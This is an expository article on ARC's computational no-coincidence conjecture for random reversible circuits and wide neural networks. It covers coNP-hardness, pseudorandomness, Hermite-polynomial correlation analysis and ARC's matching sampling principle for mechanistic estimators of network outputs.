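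Circuits with $P$ still exist for every $n$, and a random circuit has $P$ with probability far greater than $e^{-2^n}$. Of the 40,320 gates, 576 leave the bit on a given wire unchanged and another 576 always flip it, so together they make up one gate in 35. A random circuit therefore has the structure described above on its last wire with probability $35^{-n^2}/2$. At $n = 17$ that is about $2^{-1,483}$, compared with $2^{-189,100}$ for having $P$ by chance. If random circuits behave like random permutations apart from structure of this kind, practically every large circuit with $P$ has it for a reason. Under the conjecture, that reason is also always short enough to write down and easy enough to check.

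### Versions that failed

ARC first tried the principle on random graphs with three groups of $n$ vertices, where each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability $1/\sqrt n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, the expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. ARC called a triangle count outrageous if it exceeded $n^{1.75}$ by some fixed power of $n$. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, a count that high would be too unlikely to occur by chance in any of the $2^{3n^2}$ possible graphs. The verifier may only take time proportional to the number of edges, since in polynomial time it could count the triangles.

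The principle is true here, but the reason is a standard fact about matrices. The edges between each pair of groups can be recorded as a matrix of zeros and ones, with $1/\sqrt n$ then subtracted from every entry. In a random graph, the largest singular value of each matrix is around $n^{1/4}$. If the number of edges is abnormal, the verifier can accept for that reason. Otherwise, an outrageous number of triangles forces one of the three matrices to have a much larger singular value. The advice is a pair of vectors that demonstrates this, with one number per vertex. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to test the principle, even though permanents are #P-hard to compute.

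It then considered ordinary circuits with $n$ input bits and one output bit, where the coincidence is that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier can handle this case without advice by running the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accepting if all seven outputs are 1. A circuit that always outputs 1 always passes, while a random function passes with probability $1/128$, below 1%.

Ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. Once two inputs produce the same values on every wire of some layer, they produce the same values in every later layer too. More inputs merge this way as depth increases, and ARC points out that most sufficiently deep random circuits of this kind compute a constant, so it is no coincidence when one always outputs 1.

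The next version used circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. A few test runs can no longer detect the coincidence, because even a typical circuit outputs all zeros only about once in $2^n$ runs. But random circuits like these still collapse.

Reversible circuits can't collapse, because they never merge two inputs. But they also produce every output exactly once, so no output can be missing. To get around this, ARC fixed the last $n$ input bits to 0 and ignored the first $2n$ output bits. This leaves a function from $2n$ bits to $n$ bits, and $P$ is the property that this function never outputs all zeros.

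The choice of gates also matters. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that gates on two wires can only produce affine permutations, in which every output bit is a parity of some input bits, possibly flipped. For such circuits, $P$ holds exactly when $n$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns have no solution, which Gaussian elimination can check quickly.

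The Toffoli gate acts on three wires and flips the third bit when the first two are both 1. It maps 000 to itself, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros string to itself. That string is a hit, so no such circuit has $P$, and a verifier that always rejects would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's distribution avoids this problem because only one in eight of its gates maps 000 to itself. Gay and colleagues avoid it by allowing gates that flip a bit unconditionally.

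ARC would revise the conjecture's wording if someone found another trivial verifier. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

### Proving that there are no hits

Deciding whether a circuit has $P$ is coNP-hard. ARC shows this with a reduction from Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether an ordinary circuit $F$ outputs 1 on any input. Divide the $3n$ wires into blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each, write $\bar z$ for $z$ with every bit flipped, and define

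$$C'(x,y,z) = \begin{cases}(x,y,z) & \text{if } F(x)=1,\\ (x,y,\bar z) & \text{if } F(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

Applying $C'$ twice restores the input, so $C'$ is reversible. On an input that ends in $n$ zeros, $z$ is all zeros. If $F(x) = 1$, the output also ends in $n$ zeros, so the input is a hit. If $F(x) = 0$, the output ends in $n$ ones. So $C'$ has $P$ exactly when $F$ is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable".) Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so deciding $P$ is coNP-hard. Deciding $P$ is also in coNP, since a single hit proves that a circuit lacks $P$. It is therefore coNP-complete.

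The reduction also has to build $C'$ out of small reversible gates. Computing $F$ takes scratch space, and *What is a bijective proof?* (Kuperberg, 2024) explains the usual way to reset it. The circuit computes $F(x)$ on spare wires that start at 0, uses the result, and then runs the computation backwards to return the spare wires to 0. Here the last $n$ wires can serve as the spare ones, because they are all 0 on every input that could be a hit, and the circuit's behavior on other inputs doesn't matter. If $n$ is large enough to leave room for the computation, the circuit can flip just one of these wires when $F(x) = 0$.

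Reversibility doesn't make related problems easy either. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation is coNP-complete.

### Why 99% and not 100%

A 100% version of the conjecture would require $V$ to reject every circuit without $P$, rather than 99% of random circuits. An accepted advice string would then be a proof of $P$, and every circuit with $P$ would have a short proof. Since deciding $P$ is coNP-complete, this would imply NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a verifier would exist. ARC, like most theorists, believes that NP ≠ coNP, so it rejects the 100% version.

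ARC believes the 99% version because most random objects look random. Nearly every long string of random bits has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but a few don't. The 99% version lets $V$ accept any circuit that looks unusual in a way that might lead to $P$, whether or not it has $P$. For example, $V$ could start by accepting all circuits in which some types of gate are much too common.

This helps a lot with the circuits from the reduction, which compute $F$, flip something and undo the computation. $V$ can accept every circuit with this easily recognised layout, including those in which $F$ is satisfiable, because they make up a negligible fraction of random circuits. $V$ therefore doesn't have to determine whether $F$ is satisfiable, which is the hard part.

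Some false acceptances are unavoidable. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first $n$ wires unchanged and has no visible structure on the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ settings of those $2n$ wires end in $n$ zeros, and each gives a hit with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of hitting settings is 1. About 37% of such circuits ($1/e$) have $P$ by chance, so the untouched wires make $P$ unsurprising without guaranteeing it. $V$ must accept all the circuits with $P$, and if it can't distinguish them from the other 63%, it must accept those too.

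### Hiding the structure

Refuting the conjecture would require circuits that satisfy $P$ but that no verifier can distinguish from random ones, even with the best possible advice. Efficiently constructed circuits are difficult to use for this, because the process of constructing them can itself serve as advice.

Suppose $V$ accepts a circuit whenever $\pi$ is a program that prints the circuit within some fixed polynomial time and is at least eight bits shorter than a typical circuit's description. At $n = 17$, a typical description takes about 138,700 bits. There are so few programs this short that they can print at most one in 128 descriptions, so $V$ accepts fewer than 1% of random circuits. But it accepts every circuit that a fast program can generate from a somewhat shorter random seed.

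If we drop the time limit, every large circuit with $P$ has a shorter description of this kind. We can list all the circuits with $P$ in order and describe each by its position. Because $P$ is rare, the position takes fewer bits than the circuit. But recovering the circuit from its position means building the list, which takes exponential time. The conjecture would follow if there were always a short description that could be unpacked quickly, but it could also be true without one.

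Someone might instead start from a circuit with obvious structure and disguise it by repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with equivalent groups. The record of these replacements could be longer than the circuit, so it wouldn't count as a short description. It would still work as advice if its length were polynomial, because $V$ could use it to undo the replacements and recover the original structure.

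Kuperberg calls such a sequence of local replacements a circuit homotopy. If polynomially many replacements could turn every circuit with $P$ into one with an obvious reason for $P$, each sequence would be a proof of $P$, and NP would equal coNP. Kuperberg derives the same consequence from a similar assumption about efficient one-to-one correspondences between sets. So unless NP = coNP, the advice for some circuits must be weaker than a proof.

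### Do random reversible circuits look random?

The estimate $e^{-2^n}$ treats a random circuit as a random permutation, which can't be literally true. A random permutation of the 51-bit strings takes about $10^{17}$ bits to describe, while a circuit at $n = 17$ takes fewer than 140,000. But the conjecture requires only that $P$ be rare. Hilton said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the fraction of circuits with $P$ did not tend to zero, since $P$ would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

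Known theorems rule this out for closely related circuits. Gay and colleagues proved that random reversible circuits of modest depth are approximately $k$-wise independent, meaning their outputs on any $k$ different inputs are distributed almost like $k$ different random strings. For $k = 2$ we can reuse the argument from approximate counting. The number of hits has mean $2^n$ and variance at most about $2^n$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of no hits is at most about $2^{-n}$. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) also relies on Gay and colleagues for the claim that $P$ is rare.

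Larger values of $k$ give stronger bounds. A later theorem quoted by Gay and colleagues shows that circuits with about $n^3$ gates reach $k$ close to $n$. The same kind of calculation then gives an upper bound of $2^{-n^2}$ on the fraction of circuits with $P$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Circuits with the single-wire structure already make up a fraction of $35^{-n^2}/2$, so the upper bound has roughly the right form for circuits of this size. The true fraction is therefore much larger than $e^{-2^n}$, but still very small.

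Cryptographers ask for a stronger property, pseudorandomness. A family of permutations is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm that can query a permutation drawn from the family can distinguish it from a truly random one. Gowers conjectured that deep random reversible circuits have this property, and ARC cites a version for circuits of depth about $n$. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes Gowers's conjecture as still wide open. A proof would show that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP.

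One argument that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom has recently failed. In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that if we compose many simple random permutations, the result is pseudorandom as soon as it is close to four-wise independent. "Simple" means that each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) proved that random circuits of depth about $n$ have the required independence, and pointed out that the conjecture would therefore make them pseudorandom. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) then disproved the conjecture by constructing a simple random permutation whose compositions are $k$-wise independent, for any constant $k$, but not pseudorandom. This permutation is specially designed, so ordinary random circuits may well be pseudorandom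 anyway.

He and O'Donnell also have evidence that doesn't depend on the 2004 conjecture. If one-way functions exist, some distribution over reversible circuits of a fixed polynomial size is pseudorandom, even against tests that run for much longer than the circuit. But that distribution is not the one that picks every gate at random.

A proof of pseudorandomness would not settle ARC's conjecture, because pseudorandomness concerns tests that see only a circuit's inputs and outputs, whereas $V$ is given the circuit's gates and an advice string.

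### Raising the 99%

The 99% figure is arbitrary. ARC suspects that $V$ could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. In a response to ARC's post, de Bona showed how to raise the percentage step by step, given an extra assumption.

Let $V_0$ be a verifier that satisfies the conjecture. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks $P$ but $V_0$ accepts it under some advice. False positives have short proofs, consisting of the advice and a hit, so recognising them is an NP problem. Deciding whether a circuit lacks $P$ is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation $f$ such that a circuit $C$ is a false positive exactly when the circuit $f(C)$ lacks $P$.

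The new verifier accepts $C$ only if $V_0$ accepts both $C$ and $f(C)$, each with its own advice. If $C$ has $P$, then $f(C)$ does too, and $V_0$ accepts both. If $C$ is a false positive, $f(C)$ lacks $P$, and $V_0$ may reject it. De Bona assumes that one can always choose $f$ so that $V_0$ rejects $f(C)$ for at least some fixed fraction $\delta$ of the false positives $C$. He calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 1/2$, it takes 24 rounds to reduce the error rate from 1% to below one in a billion.

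The circuit can grow very large over repeated rounds. If each translation squares its size, 24 translations raise it to the power $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. This growth is still polynomial, but it is impractical. It also keeps the result from proving too much. If every translation ran in linear time, the error rate might fall fast enough to leave no false positives, which would give NP = coNP.

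The assumption is doubtful. A translation usually produces a longer circuit built to a fixed plan, and such circuits have short descriptions. The verifier that accepts any circuit with a short enough description would therefore always accept $f(C)$, making $\delta$ zero. De Bona acknowledges that the translated circuits might keep the structure that caused $V_0$ to err, but hopes that translating through an intermediate problem such as SAT would remove it. This seems unlikely to help against a verifier that checks for short descriptions of any kind.

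### Older questions about certificates

Complexity theorists had already studied weakened versions of NP = coNP, but they weakened it differently. In 1997, Steven Rudich introduced demi-bits generators. Like any pseudorandom generator, a demi-bits generator has far fewer seeds than there are strings of its output length, so most of those strings are not outputs. Giving the seed easily proves that a string is an output. To break the generator, an adversary needs short certificates that strings are not outputs, and these must cover a sizeable fraction of all strings but never an actual output. A generator is a demi-bits generator if no efficient adversary can do this.

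Refuting random formulas is a similar task. A random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 three-variable clauses has $2^{100} \cdot (7/8)^{1000}$ satisfying assignments on average, or about $10^{-28}$, so it is almost certainly unsatisfiable. A refuter must certify that most such formulas are unsatisfiable, without ever certifying a satisfiable one. In *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) derive some of their results from a version of the hypothesis that this is infeasible for random $k$-SAT, even for randomized algorithms with advice.

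| Task | Which cases need a certificate | Which false certificates are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proving NP = coNP | Every circuit with $P$ | None |
| ARC's conjecture | Every circuit with $P$ | On up to 1% of random circuits |
| Breaking a demi-bits generator | A sizeable fraction of all strings | None |
| Refuting random formulas | Most random formulas | None |

ARC's conjecture is the only one that allows false certificates, but it also requires that every true case have a certificate. Assuming that demi-bits generators exist, or that random formulas are hard to refute, therefore doesn't obviously contradict it.

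The comparison also shows why the conjecture must concern coincidences in which something never happens. If a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses were satisfiable, that would also be a very unlikely coincidence, but the satisfying assignment would be a short explanation for it.

In this area, a surprisingly small change can be enough to get from "most" to "all". Li and colleagues proved that keeping a random subset of the output bits of a demi-bits generator gives, with constant probability, a generator for which no string has a short certificate. However, their theorem concerns true statements that lack certificates, while de Bona's rounds are meant to remove false ones.

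### Evidence and opinion

ARC sampled small reversible circuits with $P$ and found that the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because small circuits have $P$ by chance relatively often. At $n = 3$, about one random permutation in 9,500 has $P$. In ARC's proposed distribution with $n^2$ layers, the single-wire structure has a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ at that size, so nearly all circuits with $P$ would probably have it by chance. The experiments must therefore have used shallower circuits or a different distribution. At $n = 8$, the single-wire structure becomes more likely than a chance occurrence of $P$, but both are then rarer than $2^{-320}$, so nobody could find an example by drawing circuits at random.

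ARC still believes the conjecture mainly because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle, but reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. Aaronson (2025), in *Archive for December, 2025*, doubts the version for neural networks. He suspects that a network with the unlikely property may, by default, have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". De Bona also leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

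The two sides disagree mainly about circuits that have $P$ because of how their gates fit together, since a counting argument makes lucky circuits implausible from about $n = 17$ on. The sceptics think that such a circuit could have no short explanation of why $P$ holds. The theory of NP and coNP gives them some support, because it suggests that many true statements have no short proofs. But the known examples come from constructions like $C'$, which a verifier can recognise and accept without a proof. A convincing counterexample would need circuits that have $P$ but have neither short proofs nor a construction that a verifier could recognise.

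The conjecture is unlikely to be proved or refuted soon. If NP = coNP, a verifier could certify $P$ without error, and since $P$ is rare, it would accept far fewer than 1% of random circuits, so the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP. A refutation that assumes NP ≠ coNP or some cryptographic conjecture seems more realistic, but nobody appears to have published one.

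A proof may be even further away, because ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Proving that a given $V$ works would require showing that no circuit of any size has $P$ by chance and goes undetected by $V$. By the estimate above, the expected number of circuits that have $P$ by chance is below $2^{-50,000}$ for all $n \ge 17$ combined, but this does not prove that there are none. ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that very probably works, even if nobody can ever prove it.

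## Random neural networks: the conjecture restated for networks

Reversible circuits are a convenient test case, but safety engineers want explanations for neural networks. To restate the conjecture for networks, we need a distribution of random networks and a property that almost none of them have by chance. This works only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly unrelated. If random networks tend to give similar outputs for all inputs, it is unsurprising that one of them never gives a certain output. The Alignment Research Center gave up on ordinary circuits for this reason.

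In an August 2025 draft, *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which random networks avoid this problem. The version they published that October and revised in January 2026 adds a formal conjecture.

### From one layer to the next

The networks have layers of $n$ units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to it, such as ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1). The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, scaled so that every sum has variance 1. The outputs are the sums in the last layer, with no activation function applied, so they can be negative.

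If we fix two inputs and redraw the weights many times, a unit's sums for the two inputs vary randomly, with some correlation $k$ between them. The unit responds identically to both inputs if $k = 1$, and its responses are unrelated if $k = 0$. For inputs whose $n$ entries are all $\pm 1$, the first layer has $k = 1 - 2d/n$, where $d$ is the number of entries that differ.

In a very wide network, the two sums are jointly Gaussian, so $k$ determines the correlation in the next layer:

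$$f(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $k$.

For ReLU and unrelated inputs, the numerator is the square of ReLU's mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the denominator is $1/2$. So $f(0) = 1/\pi \approx 0.32$. For other values of $k$,

$$f(k) = \frac{\sqrt{1-k^2} + k\,(\pi - \arccos k)}{\pi}.$$

Applying this again gives 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten, and the value tends to 1. This happens because ReLU never returns a negative number, so every input produces a positive average activation. The next layer multiplies this common part by the same weights for every input.

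Tanh is negative as often as it is positive, so it has no common part, and $f(0) = 0$. We can also remove the common part from ReLU by subtracting its mean, about 0.40. The table uses two inputs that differ in a quarter of their entries, so $k$ starts at 0.5.

| Activation function | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1 |
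| ReLU minus its mean | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0 |

An ordinary ReLU network can subtract the mean if each unit has a suitable bias, a constant added to its sum. Subtracting the mean therefore requires a particular initialisation rather than a new kind of network.

### When the correlation dies out

To cover every activation function at once, Dunbar and Aaronson write $\sigma$ as a combination of Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $z$, $z^2 - 1$ and $z^3 - 3z$. For two Gaussians with correlation $k$, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero, and the average product of the $m$-th with itself is $m!\,k^m$. The mixed terms therefore vanish, leaving

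$$f(k) = w_0 + w_1 k + w_2 k^2 + w_3 k^3 + \dots$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of $\sigma$'s mean square that comes from the $m$-th polynomial. The shares are nonnegative and sum to 1. For ReLU, the first three are $1/\pi$, $1/2$ and $1/(2\pi)$.

The first share, $w_0$, is the square of $\sigma$'s mean divided by its mean square. If the mean is not zero, $f(0)$ is positive and even unrelated inputs become correlated. If the mean is zero, $f(k)$ is a weighted average of $k$, $k^2$, $k^3$ and so on. The higher powers are closer to zero than $k$, so the correlation shrinks with every layer unless $\sigma$ is linear, in which case $f(k) = k$ and the correlation never changes.

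This is the core of their theorem. Take a fixed set of inputs, none of which is a multiple of another. As the depth grows, with the width growing fast enough alongside it, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0.$$

If the mean is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value that may be less than 1. For GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in transformers, it settles at about 0.76.

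Even when the condition holds, the decay can be slow. A small correlation is multiplied by about $w_1$ at each layer. For tanh, $w_1$ is 0.93, so reducing the correlation tenfold takes about 32 layers. For the steeper function $\tanh(4z)$, which the authors plot to make the effect visible, $w_1$ is 0.75 and the same reduction takes about eight layers.

Inputs that are almost identical take more layers to separate. If two inputs differ in one entry out of 1,000, their correlation starts at 0.998. With tanh, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by at most 18% per layer, so the correlation takes more than 30 layers to fall to 0.5. The number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of $n$.

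### The conjecture, and a counting problem

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, hidden layers of width $n$ and a depth proportional to $\log n$. A network has property $P$ if no input in $\{-1,1\}^n$ makes all its outputs negative. As in the circuit version, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every network with $P$ when given suitable advice, and rejects 99% of random networks regardless of the advice.

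As written, however, $P$ is not rare. Call an input a hit if it makes all $n$ outputs negative. The weights of the last layer are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, so any given input is a hit with probability exactly $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ inputs, so the average number of hits per network is exactly 1. If the network behaves like a random function, it has no hits with probability

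$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx 1/e,$$

or about 37%. No verifier can accept all of those networks and also reject 99% of random ones, so the conjecture would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with explanations.

The problem would remain even if the networks did not behave like random functions. Because the average number of hits is 1, each network with no hits must be offset by an extra hit in another network. If fewer than 1% of networks had no hits, then fewer than 1% could have more than one, so more than 98% would have exactly one, which is very implausible.

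ARC's circuits avoid this problem because they have $2n$ free input bits and only $n$ output bits to check. The simplest repair for networks is to check only the first $n/2$ outputs. For $n = 40$, a network then has about a million hits on average, and a random function has none with probability around $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. Six layers of 16-bit weights take only about 154,000 bits to write down, so the repaired property meets Hilton's standard for the original, that we shouldn't expect even one circuit to have it by chance.

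The repaired property also shows what goes wrong with ReLU. Because of the common part, each output of a random ReLU network leans one way, negative on most inputs or positive on most inputs. Suppose there are 100 input bits and 50 outputs to check, of which 25 are negative on 95% of inputs and 25 on only 5%. If the outputs are otherwise unrelated, the expected number of hits is

$$2^{100} \cdot (0.95 \cdot 0.05)^{25} \approx 0.001.$$

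Without the lean it would be $2^{50}$. The outputs that are usually positive exclude far more inputs than the other outputs add. In the limit of very wide hidden layers, five ReLU layers produce enough lean that nearly every random network with large $n$ has the repaired property. The explanation would be the same for almost all of these networks, so a verifier that accepted it would accept almost every network.

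### How wide is wide enough

The theorem relies on an approximation from the physics-style theory of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, which treats a network as nearly Gaussian and expands its deviation from a Gaussian in powers of $1/n$. Dunbar and Aaronson keep the first-order terms and ignore those of order $1/n^2$. They leave open how fast the width must grow with the depth, but guess in their draft that the growth is exponential, because the first-order corrections may grow exponentially from layer to layer.

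If that is right, the approximation holds for a network of width $n$ only up to a depth of order $\log n$. Separating almost identical inputs takes at least that order of depth. Nobody has worked out the constants for these networks that determine whether both requirements can be met at once.

A depth of order $\log n$ also limits how independent the outputs can be, because their correlation shrinks exponentially with depth and therefore only as a power of $n$. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence between outputs, and that networks may need exponential width to match this. But the conjecture would be trivial for networks with $2^n$ units per layer, because a verifier could run such a network on all $2^n$ inputs in time polynomial in the network's size, without advice.

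Small correlations matter because a hit depends on many outputs at once. Suppose a network has input dimension 1,000 and hidden width 1,000, and two inputs have a correlation that averages zero over random weights. In any one network, their correlation in the last layer is typically around $\pm 1/\sqrt{1000}$, or $\pm 0.032$, because it is an average over only 1,000 units. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies fluctuations of this order as the source of the non-Gaussian corrections at finite width. All the outputs share the same fluctuation, so if it is $+0.032$, the two inputs agree in sign slightly more often on each of the 500 outputs we check, and both are hits roughly 20,000 times as often as independence would predict.

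Negative fluctuations are just as common, but they don't cancel the effect because they can't lower a probability below zero. The variance in the number of hits is then too large for Chebyshev's inequality to show that the repaired property is rare, as it did for $P$ with reversible circuits. The property may still be rare, but this is unproved at the width in the conjecture. At a fixed depth, hidden layers with many more than $n^2$ units would make this effect negligible, and the network would still have polynomial size.

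A smaller problem is that the theorem covers a fixed set of inputs, while the conjecture uses all $2^n$, including $-x$ for every $x$. A tanh network without biases gives opposite outputs on $x$ and $-x$, so the two outputs never become independent. Fixing the first entry of every input to 1 removes these pairs.

### Random weights and trained weights

Dunbar and Aaronson take no side on whether their conjecture is true. They write that a verifier would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If no verifier exists, they would expect obfuscated circuits, whose workings are hidden from any efficient analysis, to arise naturally inside AI models.

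Neither inference follows from the theorem alone, because the theorem is about random weights and both inferences are about trained ones. Training starts from random weights like these but changes them to produce particular behaviour, so they are no longer independent. The theorem also covers only plain layered networks, without the attention layers that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text.

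The theorem also differs from the verifier's task in that it describes averages over the choice of weights, while a verifier has to judge one particular network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* and estimate a given network's average output over random inputs. Their estimates are accurate for most random networks, but don't establish whether an exceptional network always has an explanation.

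Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) applies the informal principle to that question. ARC argues that if a network's average output is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, there must be a structural reason. Its current guess is that advice should describe this structure by compressing the network, for example with a short program that could have produced the network's weights. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

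In December 2026, ARC got a definite answer to a different question, which was whether estimators of this kind can always beat sampling by a certain margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture that they can. That conjecture was about the size of an estimator's error, so the counterexample doesn't settle whether networks with $P$ have explanations.

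## Wide random networks: average outputs estimated without sampling

The conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved was a stronger form of the matching sampling principle, which guides most of ARC's current work. The principle is that an estimate derived from a network's weights can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. For wide networks with random weights, ARC has found an algorithm that needs less computation than sampling and never runs the network.

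### The matching sampling principle

Write $M_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$ and $x$ for a random input of $n$ bits. In a first version of the principle, the Alignment Research Center claims that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an advice string $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator must

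- take no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network;
- have a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$;
- be mechanistic.

The first two conditions require $G$ to match the performance of sampling, where the average of $N$ runs has an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}/N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $G$ must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 runs, in the time those runs would take. Without the third condition, $G$ could do this by drawing the samples, and the claim would be nearly trivial.

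Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak standard for rare outputs, because an estimate of zero often meets it. But ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do far better on highly structured networks. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. An estimator that uses this independence can measure each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need around $10^{18}$ runs.

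### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the structure of the network, while sampling generalises from the inputs it has tried. In ARC's example, a crude analysis of the weights suggests an average of 0, and the advice adds no information. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs. For $n = 20$, that is about $0.0001$.

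ARC believes that if the network outputs 1 on every input, a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until the advice includes that explanation.

As a rule of thumb, ARC counts an algorithm as mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though it admits that this isn't entirely correct. In ARC's own work, for example, Wu and colleagues compute a one-dimensional average for some activation functions by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points, and they concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic.

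To explain why such an estimator should be able to do as well as sampling, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a crude analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Over $2^{100}$ inputs, a gap that large can't be luck, so ARC infers that something in the circuit causes it. Different gates might reuse the same inputs, in which case the advice can describe the resulting correlations. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits and be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice then only has to name the ten bits, and the estimator can try every setting. If it has time for only 512, it can try those and assume 50% for the rest, which is slightly better than sampling.

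The step from "not luck" to "structure that short advice can describe" again relies on the no-coincidence principle. The example therefore explains why ARC believes in matching sampling, but anyone who doubts the principle can reject the argument.

The squared error of sampling after $N$ runs is proportional to $1/N$, so its sum over all $N$ is infinite. ARC's stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite, which amounts to a small, logarithmic speedup over sampling. Hilton and colleagues have estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula. The counterexample does not settle the matching sampling principle itself.

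### Advice that gives the answer away

The first version of the principle has a trivial solution, in which the advice string contains the network's average output and the estimator copies it.

ARC's repair is to split the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The advice must be fixed before anyone draws $c$, and the estimator then has to find the average over $x$ for that particular context. The bound on the error becomes

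$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

With 100 context bits there are $2^{100}$ averages, far too many for the advice to list, so the advice has to contain information about how the network works.

The bound averages over contexts because accuracy for every context would be too strong a requirement. The network might run $c$ as a program on $x$. The advice is written before $c$ is known, so it can't include an explanation of that program, and the estimator would have to analyse arbitrary programs without help.

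This version requires only that good advice exists, while a "train and explain" version also requires an algorithm that finds it during training.

### Random half-spaces

ARC first met the standard on a geometric problem that needs no advice. Given $k$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in $n$ dimensions, the problem is to estimate the fraction of all directions $x$ for which every product $v_t \cdot x$ is non-negative. Each condition holds for half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of $2^{-k}$. The true fraction is also the probability that a single layer of ReLUs with weights $-v_t$ outputs only zeros.

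The directions are never exactly perpendicular, however. If two of them have correlation $\rho$, both conditions hold with probability $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. To first order, the correlations multiply the estimate by

$$1 + \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{s<t}\rho_{st}.$$

For 20 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the uncorrected estimate is about $10^{-6}$. The directions form 190 pairs, each with a correlation of around $\pm 0.03$. Together, these correlations typically raise or lower the estimate by about 28%.

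The Alignment Research Center's algorithm captures such corrections by adding one half-space at a time. After each step, it replaces the function "$x$ satisfies all conditions so far" with its best polynomial approximation of a fixed low degree. Finally, it computes the average of the last polynomial exactly. Finding each polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is too slow, but working with Hermite polynomials reduces this to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

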